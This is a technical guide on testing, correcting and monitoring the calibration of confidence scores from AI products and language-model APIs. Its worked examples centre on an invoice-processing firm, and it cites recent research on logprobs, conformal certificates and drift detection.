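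Calibration at the highest scores matters most to a buyer who plans to skip checks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same overall calibration error on a proof task. But at the highest confidence level, the error was 0.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 5 for Claude and 12 for Gemini.

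One model can be overconfident and another underconfident on the same questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed models on charts and tables shown as images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 98%, but it was right 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 89% and it was right 97% of the time.

The table adds Kumar's invoice test, described earlier, because there are few recent calibration figures for the other methods.

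| Method | Test | Size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | Michael and colleagues, LifeEval | 11 models, up to 808 questions each | Average ECE of 0.037 for reasoning models, 0.150 for chat models |
| Stated | ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 models, 200 questions, three runs | Brier score from 0.103 (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 0.367 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Stated | *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* | Proof task | ECE of 0.12 to 0.13 for the best three models |
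| Stated | Sánchez, chart quiz | 34 questions in three variants | From 8 points too low to 14 points too high |
| Repeated answers | Kumar | GPT-4o, 267 invoice fields | ECE of 0.075 |
| Separate score from 40 signals | Kumar | The same 267 fields | ECE of 0.199, or 0.034 after correction |

Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that it distorts a model's internal probabilities, but that finding is no longer a good guide to the confidence a model states. The reasoning models in LifeEval also had further training after the base stage, and some were very well calibrated, with an ECE as low as 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More reasoning may also help. GPT-5's Brier score fell from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

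These figures can't replace a buyer's own test, because they don't cover newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series and a vendor's prompt can change the scores. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that both stated confidence and token probabilities depend on how the tester obtains them, and that testers should report details such as which answer they scored and what else was in the prompt. Figures from different sources also may not be comparable. For example, Scale AI's leaderboard for a very hard exam of 2,500 questions uses a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.

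### When the interface hides the probabilities

A buyer can test a vendor's confidence scores without token probabilities. A deployer building its own tool on a language model might want those probabilities, but they are often unavailable from the strongest models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Google's 3.x models no longer provide token probabilities, according to the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on its developer forum. Anthropic has never provided them, according to an article republished by O'Reilly. The article suggests the main reason is to make it harder for competitors to train copies of a model on its outputs.

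The deployer still has a few options:

- Turn reasoning off, where the model allows it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes the same restriction for that model. The test then applies only to the model without reasoning, which may be less accurate.
- Use a model with public weights. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* offers the probabilities of up to 20 alternatives at each position. They describe that model's answers, so the deployer can't attach them to answers from another one.
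- Ask the model for a number, or use the agreement among repeated answers.

The deployer shouldn't rely too heavily on any one setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that requests for token probabilities began to fail after working until a few days earlier. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that providers may also quietly serve an altered version of a model.

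### Testing a hidden probability with one question

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test calibration without seeing any probabilities. The method works for questions with two possible answers and uses logit bias, a setting that lets a user make a chosen token more or less likely.

Suppose the invoice firm asks a model whether an invoice includes sales tax, with A for yes and B for no. The model gives each letter a number called a logit, and the difference between the two logits is the log-odds of A. If the interface always returns the more likely letter, the model answers A whenever its probability is above 50%. To move that threshold to a probability t, the firm adds

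−ln(t / (1 − t))

to the logit of A. For a threshold of 90% this is −2.20. If the model still answers A, its hidden probability of "yes" is at least 90%.

The firm could find the exact probability by repeating the question with different thresholds, but that takes several calls per invoice. Plaud and colleagues ask only once per case and use different thresholds for different cases. For example, the firm tests 1,000 random invoices at a threshold of 80% and another 1,000 at 90%:

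| Threshold | Invoices at or above it | Of those, invoices that include tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 500 | 430 |
| 90% | 300 | 276 |
| Difference | 200 | 154 |

About 200 in every 1,000 invoices therefore have a hidden probability between 80% and 90%, and about 154 of those include tax. That is 77%, below the range's midpoint of 85%, so the model seems overconfident in this range. Adding up the absolute gaps across all ranges gives an estimate of the calibration error.

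This approach makes the estimated gap less precise, because the two groups contain different invoices and their random errors add up. In this example, the gap is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. If the firm could see the probabilities of all 2,000 invoices, the standard error would be about half as large. The Brier score loses less precision. Using a random threshold for each case, Plaud and colleagues can estimate it without bias, and the estimate's variance rises by at most 1/(3N) for N cases.

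The method was tested on two public question sets with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose true probabilities were available as a reference. With one call per question, it estimated the calibration error about as accurately as reconstructing each hidden probability did with four or five.

Few buyers of the leading commercial models can use the logit-bias method. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits. The method also requires the interface to return the most likely answer every time, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept the temperature setting that usually controls this. The method is mainly useful with hosts that hide probabilities but still offer logit bias.

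### A certificate based on repeated answers

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, needs only the ability to ask a question repeatedly, plus a labelled sample. The method works as follows:

1. Ask each question several times, say ten. Group the answers that mean the same, such as "42" and "forty-two", and rank the groups by size.
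2. For each labelled case, record the rank of the first acceptable answer. If no acceptable answer appeared, record the place after the last one. That place belongs to a flag meaning "none of these".
3. Calculate the reliability level, which is the number of cases where the top answer was acceptable, divided by the number of cases plus one.
4. To get a guarantee of 90%, sort the ranks of the n labelled cases and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For each new case, return that many answers from the top of its list, including the flag if the list is short enough.

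If the invoice firm labels 500 fields and the top answer is acceptable for 470, the reliability level is 470/501 = 93.8%. For a 90% guarantee, the software can return just the top answer, because the 451st-lowest rank is 1.

For a 95% guarantee, the rank in position 476 might be 2, and the software would then have to return two entries for every field. If all ten answers agree, the second entry is the flag, so even unanimous fields carry a warning. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer helps the firm decide which fields to check.

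The certificate guarantees that for at least 90% of new cases, on average, the returned list contains an acceptable answer or the flag, provided that new cases resemble the labelled ones and the product stays the same. A product that was always wrong could meet this standard by raising the flag every time. The certificate doesn't mean that 90% of the unanimous answers are right, or that fields with eight matching answers out of ten are right 80% of the time. To check how often such answers are right, the firm would have to draw a reliability diagram for the agreement scores.

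The reliability level estimates how often the top answer, meaning the most common of ten, is acceptable. The estimate is too high almost as often as it is too low. For the firm's 500 fields, the 95% lower bound is about 92%. Because the level applies to the most common of ten answers, the firm would also have to ask ten times in daily use. In Mouzouni's tests of five models on five benchmarks, levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%, and the lower bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points lower.

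### Grading free text

A clerk can usually tell whether an invoice total is right, but a contract summary may have nine correct statements and one wrong one. A calibration test for summaries needs a rule for scoring those that are partly correct.

Suppose a product gives each of 100 summaries a confidence score of 80%. The average grade is 80% if 80 summaries are flawless and 20 are useless, but also if every summary gets four of its five points right. If the score is meant to be the chance that a summary is flawless, it is calibrated in the first case but should have been 0% in the second. A buyer could instead define the event as "no error that would change a decision", or ask for a separate score for each statement. The buyer can also treat the score as a forecast of the average grade, but then shouldn't call it a probability of being right.

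Human graders will also disagree. If two graders give different verdicts on 6% of answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 3%. It could be higher, because both may be wrong on some answers where they agree. With labels like these, the firm can't verify a tolerance of one percentage point. It should have a third person settle the disagreements without seeing the confidence scores.

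Some questions, such as whether a summary is clear enough, have no single right verdict. For these, the firm could define the event as "a randomly chosen grader accepts this answer". If seven of ten graders accept each summary in a group, the right score for each summary would be 70%.

### When a model does the grading

Human grading is expensive, so many testers have another language model grade the answers. Its mistakes can make calibrated scores look miscalibrated.

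Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of bad answers and fails 2% of good ones. If a is the true share of good answers, the share it passes is

0.98a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.93a.

| Score, assuming it is calibrated | Share the grader passes |
| --- | --- |
| 98% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 70.1% |
| 40% | 42.2% |

The grader's mistakes make high scores look too high and low scores look too low, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the scores are too extreme. For example, of 1,000 answers scored at 98%, 20 are bad. The grader fails 19 of those and about 20 of the good ones, so the error rate appears to be 3.9% instead of 2%. The invoice firm breaks even at an error rate of 3%, so it would turn down a product that would have saved it money.

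To correct the result, the firm solves the equation for a:

a = (share passed − 0.05) / 0.93

A pass rate of 96.1% then gives (0.961 − 0.05) / 0.93 = 98%, as it should.

This correction works only if the firm knows the grader's error rates well. Suppose clerks check the grader on 200 good answers and find that it failed four. That suggests a rate of 2%, but anything from 0.5% to 5% is plausible. At 0.5%, a pass rate of 96.1% means 3.6% of the answers are bad. At 5%, the same pass rate gives an accuracy above 100%. The firm would need to check thousands of good answers to use the correction near its threshold. It may be cheaper to have clerks recheck the grader's verdicts, as a second clerk would recheck human labels.

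The grader's error rates may also depend on the score. Wrong answers with high scores may be especially convincing, and a grader built on the same model as the product may make the same mistakes. The grader would then pass more than 5% of the wrong answers with high scores, and the correction would make the product look better than it is. The firm should therefore measure the grader's error rates on the answers it plans to leave unchecked.

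Real graders can be much worse than the one in this example. Mouzouni found that a model that judged each answer in a single call passed between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers. If a grader passes 94% of wrong answers and 98% of right ones, it will pass 97.9% of the answers from a product that is right 98% of the time, and 96.8% from one that is right 70% of the time. Grading more answers doesn't remove this bias.

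Label errors can change the result of a calibration test even when they are rare. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examined a test that compared racial groups on COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, and found that errors in 3% to 4% of the labels could be enough.

### Confidence for a whole task

An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools. It might read an invoice, find the matching order, compare the amounts and schedule the payment. A score for the whole task has to refer to an event that covers the final result, such as "the right supplier will receive the right amount once, on the due date, and the agent changed nothing else". Timing also matters, because a score given at the start has to allow for the risk that the agent never finishes, while one given at the end applies only to finished tasks.

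If errors at different steps are independent, multiplying the steps' scores gives the chance that all the steps are right. For five steps at 95%, that is 0.95⁵ = 77%. If one bad scan causes all the errors, the steps tend to fail together, and the chance that all five are right could be as high as 95%. If the errors never coincide, it is 75%.

Multiplying the step scores works if each score is the chance that a step is right *given that all the earlier steps were right*. Step scores rarely come with that definition, and a buyer would need a label for every step to test them.

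Even then, the result would be the chance that every step is right, which can differ from the chance that the task succeeds. An agent may notice in step four that it opened the wrong order in step two, and correct the mistake. It may also do every step correctly but leave out a necessary check.

Sánchez's main experiment shows how poorly accuracy on short tasks predicts accuracy on long ones. Six models answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. Each question required two to five linked steps, each a look-up. With the full folder, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92% of the two-step questions right. If all steps were independent and equally hard, it should have got about 80% of the five-step questions right, but it got 38%. Claude Fable 5 did slightly better with five steps (71%) than with four (68%). There were only seven five-step questions, so these figures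 are rough. Sánchez also found that some of the study's conclusions depended on the automatic grader, and that two of the 41 questions were defective.

According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. How a run ended was a better guide to whether its answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it answered freely with the full folder, but only 44% of the time when it had to answer because its search budget had run out. A deployer can record how each task ended and send the forced answers to a person.

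Repeated answers are harder to use with agents than with single questions. Mouzouni's title mentions agents, but the paper's experiments used only single questions and answers. Running a long task ten times can be expensive. An agent that schedules payments could also pay the same invoice ten times unless the firm gives it a test copy of the payment system.

The best test compares the score for the whole task with the final result. But each task provides only one label, and a clerk may need an hour to check it. Sánchez recommends that agents link every claim to the document that supports it. These links would make checking faster. They would also help checkers spot a made-up explanation in an answer whose numbers are right, since a single score for the whole task can't show which part is wrong.

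## Correcting a score that fails, and testing again after updates

A buyer whose product fails a calibration test can reject the product, change the decision threshold, use the score only for ranking, or recalibrate the score. Recalibrating means using labelled cases to fit a correction that maps the vendor's score to a more accurate probability.

Rejecting the product makes most sense if the score ranks cases badly, because none of the other options can fix that. It may also be the best choice for a buyer who has few labels and doesn't expect to get more, because building a correction requires labels and checking it later requires more of them.

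Moving the threshold is often enough for a yes-or-no decision with fixed costs. If fields scored at 98% are wrong too often, but those scored at 99.5% or more are wrong only 1% of the time, the invoice firm can skip checks at 99.5% and above. It should measure that error rate on cases it didn't use to pick the threshold.

A firm whose clerks have time for a fixed number of checks can use the score only for ranking. The clerks start with the lowest scores and stop at the end of the day. This ranking doesn't require a probability, but the firm can't tell from the scores how many errors remain in the unchecked fields.

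Recalibration is worth the effort when the buyer uses the probability in a calculation. For example, correcting an error might cost $500 on a large invoice and $5 on a small one. If a check costs 75 cents, it breaks even at an error rate of 0.15% for the large invoice and 15% for the small one, so no single threshold suits both. A lender that sets interest rates from default probabilities also needs those probabilities to be accurate.

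### Three corrections, from the least data to the most

The simplest correction shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = a + log-odds of the score

The firm picks the value of a that makes the expected number of errors equal the number its clerks found. With about 100 errors in the sample, a typically has a margin of error of about 0.2. A shift works well if the odds for every score are too high or too low by the same factor, as can happen when the base rate differs between sites.

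Platt scaling adds a slope:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds of the score

A b below 1 makes overly extreme scores less extreme. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a shift alone is typically not enough if the vendor built its model on a small sample, because such a model has probably overfitted its data. For a score that isn't a probability, such as 731 out of 1,000, the buyer can use the score itself instead of its log-odds.

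Platt scaling can fit only curves of one shape, so it may leave a score miscalibrated even with unlimited data, as *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) points out. In the invoice firm's second set of test results, for example, fields scored at 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98 were right 64%, 94% and 95% of the time, yet the intercept was 0 and the slope was 1. Platt scaling would therefore change nothing, and the firm would keep losing money on the fields scored at 0.98.

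Isotonic regression would replace those scores with 64%, 94% and 95%, the shares that were right. It works when accuracy rises with the score, whatever the shape of the curve, but it needs more labels because it estimates a separate number for each group. It can also return scores of exactly 0% or 100%. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) tested corrections on 15 real datasets, using a measure that gives extra weight to confident mistakes, and found that standard methods can leave scores overconfident.

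### A worked correction

In the invoice firm's first test, fields scored at 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98 were right 62%, 86% and 97% of the time. The intercept was −0.37 and the slope was close to 1, so a shift should be enough. For a field scored at 0.98:

1. The stated odds are 0.98/0.02 = 49.
2. Adding −0.37 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.69, which gives 33.8.
3. Converting back to a probability gives 33.8/34.8 = 97.1%.

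The same steps turn 0.70 into 62% and 0.90 into 86%. These figures match the test results, but that proves little, because the firm fitted the correction to those results. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* notes that recalibrated models need another validation on an unseen sample. The firm therefore has its clerks label 2,000 new fields the following month.

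| Score | New fields | Errors the vendor's score predicts | Errors the corrected score predicts | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 410 | 123 | 157 | 153 |
| 0.90 | 990 | 99 | 137 | 143 |
| 0.98 | 600 | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| All | 2,000 | 234 | 311 | 315 |

The correction holds up, but at the corrected error rate of 2.9%, the firm can expect to gain only about 3 cents from each check it skips, not 25. Over both tests, 37 of the 1,200 fields scored at 0.98 were wrong, so the true error rate could be from about 2.2% to 4.2%. The firm still can't tell whether skipping those checks would save money, and it can't raise its threshold, because there is no higher score.

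A small sample can produce a much worse correction. Suppose the clerks had labelled only 100 fields and found 13 of 20, 42 of 50 and 30 of 30 to be right. Isotonic regression would correct the scores to the observed rates of 65%, 84% and 100%, so it would fit those 100 fields perfectly. But it would predict no errors among the 600 new fields scored at 0.98, where the clerks found 19. A sample with no errors at that score wouldn't be unusual, because 30 fields with a true error rate of 3% have a 40% chance of containing none. A shift fitted on the same 100 fields would have predicted 17 errors among the 600, because it also uses the fields with lower scores.

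A method called Venn–Abers guards against this problem. For each new field, it fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the field were right and once as if it were wrong, and combines the two results. In this example it would correct 0.98 to 96.9% instead of 100%.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared several corrections on 21 kinds of model using log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Platt scaling improved log-loss in only about half of cases, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Venn–Abers and beta calibration (a more flexible relative of Platt scaling) each reduced log-loss by about 14% on average. Models that were already good seldom benefited. These results may be too pessimistic for a buyer, because the researchers had to train each model on less data to leave some for the correction, while a buyer's correction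 doesn't affect the vendor's training. Still, a buyer should compare the corrected scores with the raw ones on fresh cases before using them.

### What a correction leaves unfixed

Recalibration gives every field with the same score the same corrected probability. If the fields scored at 0.98 include both clean print and bad handwriting, all of them are corrected to 97.1%, and the clerks still don't know which ones to check. The firm could fit a separate correction for handwriting, but it would then be adding its own information to the score, and it would need enough labels for each group.

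A successful correction also doesn't make the vendor's claim true. The vendor's scores implied 232 errors in the first test, and the clerks found 310. The firm should keep its test results for the raw scores, because any remedy in the contract will depend on those results.

### Why a passed test expires

A test result describes one product on one population during one period. The population may change, for example if the firm takes on many small suppliers who write invoices by hand. The vendor may also replace the model, or change the scale of the score without changing the outputs.

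The scale of a service's confidence scores can change over time. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial AI services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others at intervals between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed for more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. In a test on 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% in a year on the recordings where its answer stayed the same, while its accuracy across all the recordings fell by 1.5%. IBM's accuracy on the full set rose by 4%, but about a fifth of its answers changed, so the update probably fixed some mistakes and introduced others.

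After an update, a fixed threshold can select very different cases. Perspective API is a free tool that scores how toxic a comment is, and researchers commonly count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 99,000 texts that other researchers had scored by 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from about 21,700 to 11,700. The tool's operators say scores may change without an announcement.

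An update can break a buyer's own correction even if it improves the product. Suppose a product's scores are too low, and fields scored at 0.90 are right 98% of the time. The firm adds 1.69 to the log-odds, which turns 0.90 into 98%, and skips checks on those fields. The vendor then fixes the same fault, so that a score of 0.90 now means 90%, though the extracted values could all stay the same. If nobody tells the firm, its software will keep turning 0.90 into 98%. The clerks will skip fields that are wrong 10% of the time, and the firm will lose an average of $1.75 on each one.

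### A monitoring plan

No single check catches every kind of change, so the firm should combine four.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record the version with every output | Changes that the vendor announces | Silent changes, and changes in the firm's own cases |
| Resend a fixed set of inputs every week | A new model or a new scale, without waiting for labels | Changes in the firm's cases, and faults on kinds of input that aren't in the set |
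| Track the share of fields at each score | A new mix of cases or a new scale | A score that is as common as before but right less often |
| Label a steady random sample | A change in the error rate, whatever the cause | Small changes, and changes in small groups, until many labels have come in |

The fixed set could be a few dozen old invoices that cover every type of supplier and every level of score. If the software normally gives the same results when run twice on the same invoices, any difference means that it has changed. An update that alters 2% of results has a 98% chance of altering at least one in a set of 200 fields. The firm should compare the scores as well as the values, since an update can change the scale of the scores without changing the values. Because the firm already knows the right answers for this set, it can also check whether the new version makes more mistakes on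 it.

The second and third checks are most useful together. Suppose the share of fields scored at 0.98 jumps from 30% to 45%. If the scores on the fixed set have risen too, the vendor has probably changed something; otherwise, the firm's invoices have probably become easier to read.

Only the random sample shows whether the scores are still calibrated. Like the firm's random audit, it has to include fields that the clerks would otherwise skip. Labelling 100 such fields a week would cost $75.

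### Silent changes behind a language model's interface

Results are harder to compare for language models because their answers often vary between runs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example last month's and today's. Their test counts the positions where two answers have the same text. If the model hasn't changed, an answer from today should match one from last month about as well as it matches another from today.

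With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A detected change doesn't mean the product has become worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. Gao and colleagues didn't test confidence scores, so a buyer who detects a change should label some cases to check whether the scores are still calibrated.

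Later checks cost less to run or are harder to evade. Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original model. Their test, like the audit of the Llama services, is for models with public weights, because it needs a trusted copy for comparison.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require a copy of the model. It uses short prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At the lowest temperature, a setting that makes the model pick its most likely token, the model sometimes responds to such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of them appears. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for a version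 of Gao and colleagues' test with similar accuracy.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. In a larger survey, they found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 services. The method fails if the service hides the first token the model writes, as happens with some reasoning models. It also doesn't suit a finished product such as an invoice reader, because the user can't send a one-token prompt to the underlying model. Buyers of such products have to rely on their own fixed documents.

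### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose the firm tests its new labels every week and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. If the product never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% over 20 independent tests and 93% over a year of weekly tests. The firm could lower the threshold to 0.25% for 20 tests, but it would then have to decide in advance how many tests to run, and each test would be less likely to detect a real problem.

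*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) proposes e-values, which let testers check the results as often as they like. An e-value works like the winnings from a bet against the claim being tested. The paper's method is for forecasts of quantities such as temperature, and *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes.

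The invoice firm loses money if more than 3% of the skipped fields are wrong, so it bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 3%. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the rate is 6%:

- If a sampled field is wrong, it multiplies its money by 0.06/0.03 = 2.
- If the field is right, it multiplies its money by 0.94/0.97 = 0.969.

If the true error rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 = 1, so the firm can't expect to win. The chance that its dollar grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it keeps betting. The firm can therefore check after every field and raise an alarm as soon as it has $20. If clerks find six errors in every 100 fields, the money grows 3.3-fold each week and passes $20 in the third week.

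This simple bet is slow to raise the alarm after a long good period. After ten weeks with two errors each, almost nothing remains of the dollar, so if the error rate then jumps to 6%, the alarm takes 17 weeks. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, shortens the delay by spreading the stake over many bets with different starting times. If the firm starts a new bet every week, staking 1/(k(k + 1)) of the dollar on the one that starts in week k, the alarm takes seven weeks. The risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

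Farran's monitor tests whether calibration has changed, not whether it is good, so a score that is always ten points too high won't set it off. That could suit a buyer that already corrects the score. The monitor also estimates when a change began, which helps the buyer match it to an update.

In simulations on fixed samples, Henzi and colleagues' e-value test detected miscalibration less often than the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test. But the e-value test's result doesn't depend on how the tester groups the scores. For one set of corrected predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 depending on the grouping.

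The absence of an alarm from a monitor is also weak evidence that no drift has occurred. In a robot example in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), a monitor of this kind raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 runs under the largest drift tested.

The limit must be higher when outcomes arrive late. Under a formula in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a lender that forecasts each month whether borrowers will default within 12 months should wait until its dollar has grown to about $135.

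The guarantee can also fail if errors come in clusters. One bad scan that spoils five fields would multiply the firm's money by 32, so the firm should sample only one field from each invoice. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasts, at every limit tested, because the data broke the detectors' assumptions. The paper recommends running a monitor on clean data first, which the firm could do by replaying labels from a period when nothing changed and counting the alarms.

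### What should trigger a full retest

A full retest means labelling a new random sample and running the equivalence test again at the firm's threshold. The firm should do this when:

- the vendor announces a new version, or the recorded version number changes
- results on the fixed set differ by more than they normally do between two runs
- the share of fields at any important score moves beyond a limit set in advance
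- the e-value reaches 20
- the firm starts using the product on a new kind of case, or changes its settings or threshold
- a year has passed since the last full test

Until the retest is complete, clerks should resume checking every field that the change might affect. If the alarm turns out to be false, they will have done little unnecessary work. Adjusting the scores automatically after every alarm is riskier. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage.

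The retest also shows what kind of repair the score needs. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and the predictions become too low overall. Xu therefore tests the level of the predictions separately from the slope, which measures how strongly the score is related to the outcome. The slope test takes the month's number of early repayments as given and checks only whether they came from the loans with high scores.

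From 2016 to August 2025, the level left its permitted range for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged. The test for a slope below the permitted minimum never raised an alarm for either, although a more sensitive rule detected a fall in the unchanged model's slope in April 2018. A new shift is enough if only the level has moved. If the slope has fallen too far, Xu would review the model itself, and a buyer should reconsider whether to keep the product.

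Refitting a correction regularly seems worthwhile. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none. Simple recalibration did at least as well as re-estimating the whole model, often with much less data.

The firm should decide before launch who can order a retest and who can suspend the product. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that the people who challenge a model have the expertise to judge it, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. At the invoice firm, that probably rules out the manager whose budget benefits from fewer checks. The head of accounts, who answers for wrong payments, would be a better choice. That person should be able to restore the checks the same day, without the vendor's agreement.
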